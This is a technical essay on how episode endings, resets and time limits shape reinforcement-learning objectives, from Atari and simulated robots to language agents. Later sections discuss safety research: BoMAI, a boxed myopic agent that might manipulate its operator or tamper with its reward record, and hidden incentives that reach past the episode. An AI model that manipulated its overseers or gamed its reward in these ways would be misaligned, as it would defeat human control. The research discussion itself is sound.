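Many Atari games give the player several lives. When the player loses one, the game continues with the same score. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 2015 work on DQN, an early deep-learning system for these games, ended training episodes whenever the agent lost a life. Its test episodes still ran for the whole game. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) describes ending episodes at a lost life as adding artificial episode boundaries to the replay memory, the store of past steps that the algorithm learns from. It lists the same setting for three of DQN's successors.

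The *Atari Wrappers* documentation for Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, describes a component that treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode but resets the game only when it is over. According to the source code, a reset call after a lost life performs one step in which the player does nothing, and the next episode continues from there.

The learning target for the fatal move is therefore its immediate reward and nothing more. Suppose the player reappears beside a bonus worth 50 points. The agent may collect the bonus a second later, but it adds nothing to the value of the move that lost the life. As *Observe and Look Further* (2018) explains, this makes an agent risk-averse, because an action that ends the episode has a value of 0. (It does so only where staying alive is worth more than 0, as it usually is in these games.)

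Lost lives in Atari games complicate the reset argument. The player comes back in a fuller sense than the corridor robot does, since it continues the same game with its score intact. But when training treats a lost life as the end of an episode, that episode's return still excludes any reward earned afterward.

The setting also creates a mismatch between training and testing. An agent trained on the score per life has no reason to give up a life for points it could earn with the next one, or to be more careful with its last life than with its first. Training on the score for the whole game gives it a reason to do both. Machado and colleagues say that agents often struggle to learn that losing a life matters if episodes end only when the game does, but that ending them at each lost life can also hurt performance. They recommend using only the game-over signal. When Castro and colleagues compared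 the two settings, ending episodes at a lost life helped in some of the simpler games, and the choice mattered less for DQN than for a newer algorithm.

### Time limits that are not endings

Pardo and colleagues' work on time limits has the opposite combination, a reset without an end to the return. They give one learning target for each kind of time limit. If the task really ends at the limit, the target for a step with reward r is

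$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at every ending} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat v(s', \text{time left}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where s′ is the next state. If the limit is only there to break training into short runs, the target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at true terminal states} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a hopper gets a reward of 1 per step, never falls, and has a discount factor of 0.99. Over an endless run, its return from any step is 100. If a limit of 200 steps counts as an ending, the return is 86.6 from the first step and only 1 from the last. The second target adds the discounted value of the next state, so the last step is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100, which is again 100. Because the value doesn't drop as the limit approaches, the hopper gains nothing by throwing itself forward just before time runs out.

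Under this method, an agent can estimate the return from an endless run even if none of its own runs lasted more than 200 steps. It doesn't receive the remaining time as an input, so a hop at step 200 looks the same to it as a hop at step 50, and it has plenty of data on what follows a hop at step 50. Each estimate rests on the estimate for the next state, and this chain can extend well beyond any single run. That is how the hopper that Pardo and colleagues trained on 200-step runs could keep going for a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. The estimates have to be reliable for this to work, so the researchers recommend varied starting states, which let short runs cover more of the situations an agent would meet later.

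In a small grid world from the same paper, the choice of target changes where the agent goes. Reaching one corner gives a reward of 50, and reaching the opposite corner gives 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying put gives 0, and every run stops after at most three steps for both of the agents compared. An agent that knows the remaining time and treats the limit as an ending heads for the nearest rewarded corner if it can get there in time, and otherwise stays where it is. An agent trained with bootstrapping at the limit always heads for the corner worth 50, even from squares too far away to reach it in three steps.

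In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) repeated the comparison with a different algorithm on simulated walking robots. Bootstrapping at the limit helped significantly, most of all for the two robots that reached the limit most easily.

None of this adds the next episode's rewards to the return. Pardo and colleagues stress that in their method the agent never experiences a transition from the last state of one run to the first state of the next. So a truncated run doesn't support the idea that the agent "comes back" either, because the return treats the run as if it had continued.

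### Reward per step

Some tasks have neither an end nor a reset. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, give the examples of managing inventory, recommending content and managing investments, where nobody can return the world to its starting state. They also count some tasks with resets as continuing tasks. For example, a robot learning to walk may fall and go back to its starting position. If its designer still cares about the reward it earns afterwards, the reset is treated as another transition, perhaps with a penalty.

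A common objective for such tasks is the *average reward*, the reward per time step over an unending run. If the run consists of episodes joined by resets, the average has a simple form. Let the agent complete N episodes with undiscounted returns G₁ to G_N and lengths T₁ to T_N. Its reward per step so far is

$$\frac{G_1 + G_2 + \dots + G_N}{T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_N}$$

Dividing the top and the bottom by N turns them into the average return and the average length. As N grows, these approach their expected values, so

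$$\text{average reward} = \frac{\text{expected return per episode}}{\text{expected length of an episode}}$$

Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proves this differently, from the recursion that defines values. The proof requires that the expected episode length be finite and that each episode start in the same way however the last one ended. The first condition rules out balancing a pole with no time limit, because a good policy might keep the pole up forever. A robot that could break the door for all later runs would violate the second condition, and the formula would no longer hold.

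Because the length is in the denominator, a policy can do better by finishing sooner, even if it collects much less. Suppose one policy collects 120 over 30 steps and then falls, while another collects 3,000 over 1,000 steps. If each policy's reward is spread evenly over its steps, the comparison looks like this:

| Objective | 120 over 30 steps | 3,000 over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Return of one episode, no discount | 120 | 3,000 |
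| Return of one episode, γ = 0.99 | 104 | 300 |
| Average reward | 4 | 3 |
| Discounted reward through every reset, γ = 0.99 | 400 | 300 |

The long episode scores higher in the first two rows and lower in the last two. The order here depends on whether the objective counts reward after the reset, not on discounting.

The short policy's advantage depends on resets being quick and carrying little penalty. If each fall carried a penalty of more than 30 and the long policy never fell, the long policy would have the better average. A simulator resets instantly, but someone has to pick up a real robot, and Farrahi and Mahmood note that the robot can't act in the meantime. If every reset took 11 steps with no reward, the averages would be about 2.93 for the short policy and 2.97 for the long one.

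The two objectives can't disagree in this way if every episode has the same length. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) shows that the best possible average reward is then the best possible return divided by that length. But many training tasks let the length vary, and it can change a lot as a policy improves. In one of Huang's experiments, the average episode became seven times as long during training.

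A constant bonus at every step favours long episodes if the return stops when an episode ends, but it raises the average reward equally under every policy. Designers of simulated robots often give a small reward for each step spent upright, which works because a fall ends the bonuses. If the simulator stands the robot up again and the bonuses resume, the robot loses much less reward by falling.

### A hopper that keeps falling

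Farrahi and Mahmood encountered this problem with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots. In the usual version, a fall ends the episode. They built a version that ignored the termination signal and used reward centering. When the simulated hopper fell, this version recorded a transition from the state just before the fall to the first state after the reset.

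The hopper's reward was 1 for every step except the one on which it fell, plus its forward speed, minus a penalty for forceful movements. Farrahi and Mahmood trained both versions for a million steps. In most runs, the version without endings earned more reward per step than the ordinary one. But its return from one reset to the next stayed below 1,000, and a hopper that stood still would have scored about 1,000. It had learned to dive forward, fall, be reset to a standing position and dive again. Diving is faster than hopping, and because of the reset, the hopper lost little reward by falling.

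Here the hopper dived repeatedly because the reward after each reset counted, unlike in the "photo finish", where it dived once because nothing after the end counted.

To fix the behaviour, Farrahi and Mahmood removed the constant reward of 1 and added a reward of −500 for each fall. The version without endings then did as well as the ordinary one, even when they scored both by return under the original reward function. They made similar changes for three other simulated robots, with penalties of 50 or 100.

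They blame the repeated falls on a faulty reward function, which seems only partly right, because the same function produces proper hopping when a fall ends the return. A fall then loses the hopper all the reward it would have earned afterwards. When the objective also counts rewards after the reset, the hopper loses only the bonus for one step before it starts earning again. The original reward function relied on a fall ending the return to discourage falling, and the penalty of 500 replaced that deterrent.

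SAC still used a discount factor below 1, so the result isn't a pure test of average reward. The hopper was trained to maximize discounted reward, including reward after every reset, as in the last row of the table above.

Wan and colleagues compared the two objectives across four algorithms and five simulated robots. One set of policies learned from reward up to the reset, and the other learned from reward through every reset, with a penalty of 10 for each reset. They ran all the policies for 10,000 steps in the version of each task with no episode endings. The policies trained through resets received more reward per step in 16 of the 20 algorithm-robot pairings and had more resets in 13, though some of the differences are small enough to be noise.

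With SAC on the humanoid robot, the policy trained on single-episode returns fell 1.4 times on average and received a reward of 6.16 per step. The policy trained through resets fell 163.5 times, or about once every 61 steps, but received 8.01 per step. The penalty of 10 per fall reduced its reward by only about 0.16 per step.

In a follow-up experiment, Wan and colleagues varied the penalty for falling. With SAC and a penalty of 1, the humanoid fell about 215 times in 10,000 steps. With a penalty of 100, it fell about twice, and its reward per step, excluding penalties, was almost the same (7.61 against 7.64). So the falls weren't necessary for a high reward. With the smaller penalty, avoiding them would have raised the objective very little.

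### Returns that cover several episodes

An objective can also count reward after some resets but not others. *Meta-reinforcement learning* trains an agent to adapt quickly to a new task, and one way to do this is to give it several attempts and add up the reward from all of them.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) calls such a series of episodes a *trial*. In the paper's maze experiment, each trial has a new maze containing a target, and the maze stays the same for every episode of the trial. The agent gets 1 for reaching the target and loses 0.04 per step. It is a recurrent neural network, whose internal state can serve as memory. This memory carries over between episodes of the same trial, but not between trials.

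Training maximizes the total discounted reward across all episodes in a trial. The best strategy is to explore the maze efficiently in the first episode, remember where the target is, and go straight there in the second. If the return included only the first episode, the agent would gain nothing from remembering the maze after reaching the target.

Researchers now use the same idea to train language models that act as agents. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a small language model up to three attempts at each task. Every attempt started from the same state, but the model could see a record of its earlier attempts, along with its own written reflections on what had gone wrong. The return for an action at step t of attempt n is

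$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where N is the number of attempts, counted from 0. The first term is the ordinary return for the rest of the current attempt. The sum adds the full return of each later attempt, multiplied by a second discount factor for every reset in between. This factor was 0.6 by default, so reward from the second attempt counted for 60% in the first attempt's return and reward from the third for 36%.

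Suppose a model has up to three attempts and stops after a success. A success is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, with no discounting within an attempt. A model that guesses with a 30% chance of success each time, without learning, has an expected return of 0.30 + 0.13 + 0.05, or about 0.48. A model that fails the first attempt while gathering information, then always succeeds on the second, has a return of 0.6. If only the first attempt counted, the guessing model would score 0.3 and the information-gathering model would score 0.

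The results fit this arithmetic fairly well. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, next to the best of the methods that trained on single episodes:

| Task | First attempt, single-episode training | First attempt, multi-episode training | Within three attempts, single-episode training | Within three attempts, multi-episode training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
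| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, a simulated online shop, the model trained on several episodes did worse on its first attempt and much better by the third. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it did slightly better from the start, possibly because a Sokoban player can see the whole board and so gains less from using an attempt to explore.

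Other language-agent methods differ in what they carry across the reset and which rewards they count. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the environment resets after each episode, but the model keeps the whole transcript of earlier episodes. *MAGE* (2026) trains a model on a series of episodes with a memory of reflections and uses the reward from the last episode as the learning signal, so an early episode matters only through what the model carries forward from it.

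Reward from a later attempt can also reach actions that did nothing to earn it. *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) warns that if a failed attempt leads to a successful retry, a simple multi-episode return gives positive credit to the steps that caused the failure. Its method divides the failed attempt at the point where it went wrong and treats the steps on either side differently. As with the falling hopper, reward from after a reset counts towards the actions that led to the reset. With a weight of 0.6, however, succeeding at once is still worth more than succeeding after a failure.

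A multi-episode return makes the end of the trial final, instead of the end of each episode. After the last episode of a trial, Duan and colleagues' agent gets no credit for anything in the next maze and doesn't keep its memory of the old one.

### Where the finality claim holds

The corridor robot makes it possible to compare these objectives directly. Suppose it always rolls straight ahead, with γ at 0.9, and has just taken the step into the door for a reward of 10:

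| Objective | What counts from that step onwards | Is the door final for the return? |
|---|---|---|
| Return of one episode | 10 | Yes |
| The same, with bootstrapping at time limits | 10 | Yes, but a time limit is not an ending |
| Discounted reward through every reset | 10 + 0.9 × 29.9 = 36.9 | No |
| Average reward through every reset | All later rewards, at 3.3 per step | No |
| Return over two episodes, with a weight of 0.6 on the second | 10 + 0.6 × 8.1 = 14.9 in the first, 10 in the second | Only in the second |

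An episode's end is therefore already final under the standard episodic return if it comes at a true terminal state, but not under objectives that add up reward across resets. The simulator and the algorithm's name are not enough to identify which kind of objective an agent had, since Farrahi and Mahmood used versions of SAC to train hoppers on both kinds.

For methods that bootstrap one step at a time, a single line of code can determine what counts after an episode ends. Gymnasium recommends computing the target as the reward plus γ × (1 − *terminated*) × the value of the next state, where *terminated* is 1 at a true terminal state and 0 otherwise. When it is 1, the end is final. When it is 0, the return follows the interrupted run if the next state is the last one before the reset, but includes the next episode if the next state is the first one after the reset.

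## What does the reset do for learning?

A reset sets the state in which the next episode starts, so the claim that it matters only to learning across episodes needs one qualification. That claim is part of the argument that episode ends are already final.

### Where the reset enters the objective

The value function gives a separate expected return for every state, so training needs a way to combine them into one score for a policy. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, write the standard score as

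$$J(\pi) = \sum_s d_0(s)\, V^\pi(s)$$

where V^π(s) is the value of state s under the policy π, and d₀(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s. This d₀ is the *start-state distribution*, and each reset draws a state from it. Suppose a script puts the corridor robot at its usual start half the time and on tile 2, next to the door, the other half. Rolling straight ahead then scores 0.5 × 8.1 + 0.5 × 10, or about 9.1.

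The resets determine how much weight each state gets, but nothing the robot does affects where a reset puts it. The script draws each start independently of how the last episode ended, so the robot can't get a better start by reaching the door in a particular way.

The weights often don't affect which policy is best. Rolling straight ahead is best from every tile, so it is also best under any mixture of tiles. The weights do matter when one policy has to compromise between starts. Suppose the robot starts three steps to the left of the door in 70% of episodes and three steps to the right in the rest. It can't tell which side it is on, and it has to keep rolling in one direction. Rolling right scores an average of 0.7 × 8.1, or 5.7, and rolling left scores 2.4. Swapping the proportions would make rolling left the better policy. Neural networks can have a milder version of this problem, since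 a change that improves behaviour in one state may worsen it in another.

### The same policy, sooner

Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) come close to testing the claim directly in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*. Their simplest task was a 120-by-120 grid with a goal 40 steps from the start and a reward of 1 for reaching it. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. In some runs, the script also returned the agent to the start with a fixed probability at each step. These resets left the table unchanged.

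With moderate reset rates, the agent learned the 40-step route after less training, partly because resets cut short long detours, which helps even a random walker find the goal. But learning sped up by more than the random walker's search did. In this task, value estimates spread backwards from the goal one step at a time. The routes that reach the goal between resets are shorter, so each success carries the estimates closer to the start.

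Another grid had a cliff between the start and the goal, and an occasional gust of wind could blow the agent over the edge. The discount factor changed the best route, and low values favoured a long detour away from the cliff. Resets changed how fast the agent learned but not the best route. This follows almost directly from the experiment's design, because the researchers kept resets out of both the rewards and the updates.

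In the cliff grid, the agent could also return to the start by falling off the cliff. A fall gave the agent a reward of −100 and moved it to the start, and the algorithm included that transition in its updates. The value of stepping over the edge therefore included the rewards the agent could expect afterwards. The reset moved the agent to the same place, but it did not follow from the agent's actions, and the algorithm did not include it in the updates.

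The guarantee that the best policy stays the same applies to tabular learning, not neural networks. Zhou and colleagues also trained a network to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. Resets helped when the valley was deep and the only reward was at the top, but not when the valley was shallow enough for the car to get out reliably without them.

### Practice from chosen states

Resets let an agent practise a task from the same initial states without first learning how to get back to them (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024, *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*). Trial and error depends on this repetition, because the agent has to try different actions from the same state to find out which is better. Resets also get the agent out of bad states, such as having fallen over, which are usually harder to leave than to enter.

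A designer can also use resets to start the agent in states it would rarely reach by itself. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, measure how well the start states cover the states an optimal policy visits. For each state, they divide the share of time the optimal policy spends there by the probability that training starts there, and take the largest ratio. An optimal corridor robot spends about a third of its time on each of the three tiles before the door. If training starts on each tile equally often, the ratio is about 1. If it starts on tile 2 only 1% of the time, the ratio is about 33.

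For some basic algorithms, the upper bound on the number of updates grows with the square of this ratio, so the bound would be about a thousand times higher in the second case. This bound describes the worst case, and the robot would pass over tile 2 on its way to the door anyway. For a more sophisticated method, the same paper gives a bound that doesn't depend on the ratio.

An agent doesn't have to train from the same start states it is scored from. *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) credits Kakade and Langford with showing that, under certain conditions, training from a more even spread of states improves performance from the original start states. In an experiment in *Position* (2024), a broad spread of start states tended to improve the policy across the whole state space, though none of the methods learned values close to the optimal ones.

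Language-model training can use resets in a similar way. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a model that writes out a solution step by step and gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right. The standard method gives every step the same credit. With resets, the model instead picks out the first wrong step in a failed solution, goes back to just before it, and writes several new continuations. These share everything up to the reset, so any difference in reward comes from what the model wrote after it, and the algorithm adjusts only that part. On coding problems, the model learned two to three times as fast as with the standard method.

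### A robot arm with and without resets

Farrahi and Mahmood, who trained the hopper that kept falling to get itself reset, also ran an experiment in which resets had no such side effect. A simulated arm with two joints had to bring its fingertip to a goal and almost stop there. It got a reward of 100 for each success and nothing otherwise, and the goal moved only after a success. In one condition, the simulator put the arm back near its central position every 50 steps without moving the goal. In the other, it never reset the arm. Each condition had ten runs of one million steps.

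Most runs without resets failed or learned much more slowly. Without resets, the states the arm visited in the first 200,000 steps also had much lower variance, because the arm often stayed still for long periods or got stuck at the limit of its base joint. The return continued past the resets, and the researchers added no transition for them to the training data. So the agent had the same objective with and without resets, and the resets mainly changed the experience it learned from.

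Resets might account for part of the gap simply by putting the arm in a good position, since the researchers measured reward during training. But two changes to the algorithm recovered the lost performance without resets. One was a standard way of rescaling signals inside the value network, and the other made the policy more random whenever reward stopped improving. The resets had probably been making up for poor exploration. In five other tasks with sparse rewards, learning succeeded without them.

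Resets can widen or narrow the range of states an agent visits. Wan and colleagues trained four algorithms on five simulated robots, both without resets and with random resets at rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 steps. Without resets, a humanoid that was supposed to stand up got trapped in a small set of bad positions, and resets moved it out. A swimming robot stayed close to its starting position with resets, but without them the angle of its front segment drifted to about −50 radians, or eight full turns, so the networks kept receiving inputs unlike any they had seen before. When the researchers rewrote the angles so that a full turn gave the same number again, three of the four algorithms did significantly better without resets.

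### Errors that would end all learning

A learner that can't get out of a bad state by itself may depend completely on resets. *When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset* (Zhang and Weihs, 2023) describes a car with a wheel stuck in a pothole and a robot that drops an object out of reach. The robot may keep moving its arm for another million steps, but it will learn nothing more about picking up that object.

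*REVERSAL-BENCH* measures this with a simulated arm that pushes an object around a table. As the researchers moved the goals closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for agents trained without resets, but stayed at zero for agents trained with them. In a matching version with a shelf to catch it, the object left the table just as often but never ended up out of reach. That result is partly by design, since the shelf is there to make every fall recoverable.

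An agent may need only a few resets to learn. Zhang and Weihs had agents request a reset only when a set of measures indicated that they were stuck. On a task of finding objects in simulated homes, their agents had a higher success rate than agents given ordinary episodic training, and used 99.97% fewer resets.

Without resets, there are problems that no learning algorithm is guaranteed to solve. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes one called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell in advance which is which. With resets, an agent can find out by trying each action once.

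Plaut and colleagues note that nearly all learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error, for example through periodic resets. They replace this assumption with a mentor, whom the agent can ask what to do in unfamiliar situations, so that it doesn't have to cause a disaster to learn about it. They prove that if the agent can transfer knowledge between similar states, its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both tend to zero.

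### An agent that lives once

"Heaven or Hell" involves a single irreversible choice. An agent with one life also has trouble learning about a risk it faces repeatedly, as Martin and colleagues show in two theorems about AIXI and related agents.

Theorem 10 compares a dangerous world with a safe one. In the dangerous world, the agent can die, so the probabilities of its next observations add up to less than 1. The safe world is a *normalized* version of the dangerous one, with those probabilities scaled up to add up to 1, which makes death impossible. Anything the agent survives to observe is at least as probable in the safe world. The agent's belief in the dangerous world relative to the safe one therefore never rises, and it falls each time the agent survives a risk of death.

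Suppose the true risk is 10% at every step, and the agent starts out giving the two hypotheses equal weight:

| Steps survived | Belief in the dangerous world | Estimated risk at the next step | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 10% |

The agent updates its beliefs correctly at every step, but the only evidence that could favour the dangerous world is its own death, which it never observes.

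Theorem 11 extends the result to all the programs AIXI considers, which is why AIXI's estimated risk of death tends to zero even when its actions could kill it. To prove this, Martin and colleagues show that the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of the normalized world have a finite expected sum over all time. The differences must then shrink to zero, and because the normalized world contains no risk of death, AIXI's estimate of that risk shrinks to zero too. The proof requires the true world to be computable. It also relies on AIXI's particular way of giving more weight to shorter programs, so it doesn't cover every agent that learns by weighing hypotheses.

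The theorem describes the beliefs of survivors, and there may be very few of them. At a constant risk of 10% per step, about 0.5% of agents would survive the 50 steps in the table.

It also applies only to the actions the agent takes. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can stay where it is, with no risk of death, or jump off a cliff and certainly die. AIXI never jumps, so its survival doesn't favour either hypothesis. The agent can become sure that it will go on living and still believe that a jump would kill it.

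A learner trained with resets can get the evidence that a single-life agent lacks. If each training step carries the same 10% risk of ending the episode, 1,000 episodes will contain about 10,000 steps and 1,000 endings, which gives an estimate close to 10%. The first ending rules out the normalized world, where endings have zero probability. The learner may also have data about the cliff from an earlier run that went over it.

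Resets let a learner collect data on many endings, including which actions led to them and how much reward came before them. This counts against the part of the reset argument that treats resets as a reason to think training teaches an agent nothing about permanent endings. But the data cover only the endings that occurred in training, and they usually affect the trained agent only through changes to its policy.

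## Can training favour giving up reward now for reward in a later episode?

An agent can learn from every past episode and still choose each action only for reward in the current one. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) base a safety design on this combination in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is "myopic" in that it ignores reward beyond the current episode. Like the related agent AIXI, it is a mathematical ideal.

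### An agent in a sealed room

BoMAI's computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps.

Suppose BoMAI could talk the operator into setting up a scheme that would give it control of a company. The scheme couldn't start until the door opened, and by then the operator would already have given every reward in the episode. Control of the company might bring plenty of reward in later episodes, but BoMAI doesn't count that reward when it picks its actions. An earlier paper on the design, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), argues that even an omniscient BoMAI would therefore carry on with its tasks.

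This argument needs more than a final ending, because the agent acts on what it has learned to believe about its reward. Each reward is recorded in computer memory, which someone could alter after the door opens. BoMAI might hypothesize that its reward is the number the memory ends up holding, not the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed. If it believed the memory hypothesis, it would have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process that later rewrites the record.

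Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour hypotheses that need little memory to compute an episode. If a hypothesis rules out any effect of the outside world on the reward, that world can be treated as frozen until the door opens, whereas under the memory hypothesis it has to be tracked. Their *Space Requirements Assumption* is that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis of the harmful kind needs more memory than the true one. If so, and if the penalty on memory is severe enough, BoMAI will probably eventually settle on harmless hypotheses for good. The theorem doesn't specify when, so it offers no protection in the early episodes.

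The evidence for the assumption is limited, and Cohen and colleagues call it preliminary. They looked at ten simulated control tasks and found that agents that succeeded at larger tasks tended to have wider neural networks. As a next step, they suggest a closer test that compares a model of one environment with a model of the same environment plus its surroundings.

BoMAI also avoids a difficulty that trained systems face, because it chooses actions by explicitly searching for the policy with the highest expected reward in the current episode. Exploration can reduce reward now and help later, but BoMAI's exploration follows a separate rule, under which a human mentor controls whole episodes when there is a lot to learn. In ordinary training, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy over many episodes, and whether the policy ends up ignoring later episodes depends on what those adjustments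 respond to.

### The episode that training responds to

In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith defines the *intuitive episode* as the natural-seeming unit that designers pick, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time after an action that training actively punishes the model for not optimizing. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happens later can affect the training updates. It may be much shorter, but designers don't make it shorter just by calling a shorter unit an episode.

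Training can put pressure on a language model that extends beyond what a designer calls an episode. The model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a designer could call each prediction an episode. But as Carlsmith understands it, the usual architecture lets the computation done at one token help with later ones, and training rewards the model for using it that way.

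Carlsmith also describes an agent that each day can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode. An agent that always gives collects 10 a day, compared with 1 for an agent that always takes. Carlsmith concludes that at least some algorithms would not necessarily reinforce giving, even though the habit brings in more reward overall.

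### Playing against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested a game of this kind. It is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action. The agent observes nothing, so it can't check what it did last time. Its reward at each step is:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
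|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. If the return included the next reward with a discount factor γ, cooperating would change the return by −1/2 + γ, so cooperation would be best whenever γ was above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which makes each "episode" a single time step, so the agent should defect.

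Their basic learner used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm that adjusts the probability of an action according to the reward that followed it. The policy had one adjustable number, θ, which determined the probability p of defecting. The average update to θ is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{defect}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{cooperate}]\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)$$

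The previous action adds the same amount to the expected rewards for cooperating and defecting, so it cancels out of the difference between them. The remaining difference favours defection, so the policy shifts towards defecting however often it has cooperated before. In the experiments, basic learners of this kind almost never ended up cooperating.

The same calculation helps with a doubt that Carlsmith raises about the daily example. The reward from yesterday's giving might reinforce giving again today. Suppose the agent gives half the time and training reinforces actions by how far the reward exceeds the average, which is 5.5. After a day of giving, giving again brings 10, which is 4.5 above average, so that update can reinforce giving. But taking would have brought 11, which is 5.5 above average. After a day of taking, giving falls 5.5 below average and taking falls 4.5 below. Taking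 earns 1 more than giving in both cases, so the reward from yesterday's giving makes individual updates noisier without favouring giving.

### A second round of selection

Krueger and colleagues then trained the same short-sighted learners with *population-based training*. This method trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Every few steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The researchers ranked learners by their reward on the last step before each comparison.

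That reward is still for a single step, but it depends partly on what the learner did just before. For a learner that cooperates with a steady probability c, the expected reward at any step is

$$c - \tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The first term is the benefit left over from the previous step. REINFORCE can't give the policy credit for this benefit, so it lowers c. Selection between learners does count the benefit, so it tends to favour a higher c. In large populations with frequent comparisons, this selection often outweighed the effect of REINFORCE and the learners cooperated, even though every individual update still had γ = 0.

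Cooperation also appeared when the comparison came after every single step, which is harder to explain, because a learner that switches to defecting does better at first. The appendix of the paper starts to trace a case with five learners that always cooperate until one of them, A, switches. Carrying the same rule further gives:

| Step | Learners defecting | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of the other three | Result of the selection |
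|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | B becomes a copy of A |
| 2 | A and B | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | A becomes a copy of B, so no change |
| 3 | A and B | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | A becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | B | −1 | −1/2 | 0 | A stays a cooperator |
| 5 | B | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | B becomes a cooperator |

Defection spreads for one step and then dies out, because the defectors' earlier choices lower their later rewards. A learner with a high reward has probably been cooperating recently, so copying the learners with the highest rewards mostly copies cooperators. This sustains cooperation better than it starts it, because a lone cooperator among defectors would get −1 on its first step and be the next one replaced.

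Two control experiments separated these explanations. The first used REINFORCE as the outer process too, summing reward over the last few steps. Cooperation appeared only when the sum covered more than one step, which points to selection over a longer period. The second used Q-learning with no outer process, which isolates the correlation between what a learner does now and what it did before.

### How a short-sighted Q-learner came to cooperate

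The Q-learner kept a running average of the reward that had followed each action. It usually took the action with the higher average, but explored with probability 0.1. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would learn to defect. But the agent mostly repeats its previous action, so each action usually follows another of the same kind.

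During a run of cooperation, occasional defections each earn 1/2, which raises the average reward for defecting until it becomes the preferred action. The agent then defects repeatedly, gets −1/2 each time, and the average falls until cooperation is preferred again. The two averages can stay close together for a long time. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in the main text, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

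The effect was less common than those five runs suggest. The agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. All 30 started the agent with a false memory of having defected and received −1/2, and in a state where the previous action was cooperation. Without some help like this at the start, the agent always learned to defect. In the runs where it did cooperate, it was still cooperating when the researchers extended the experiment from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

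So the Q-learner's target included no reward from later steps, and there was no selection between learners. It cooperated because its estimates for the present step were wrong, and its own behaviour kept them wrong. This is a weaker case of training favouring a sacrifice than population-based training, where the cooperators actually scored higher and were selected for it.

### Moving the learners around

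Krueger and colleagues mostly removed the effect by rotating the learners between copies of the environment, which they call *context swapping*. A learner that cooperates still loses the 1/2 itself, but the benefit of 1 goes to whichever learner arrives next. In population-based training, this helps a competitor, so cooperators no longer rank higher. In Q-learning, it removes the link between an agent's present action and the previous action in its environment, and none of the Q-learners mostly cooperated. The method was less reliable for populations of 10 with a comparison after every step, where cooperation still reached 20% in some cases.

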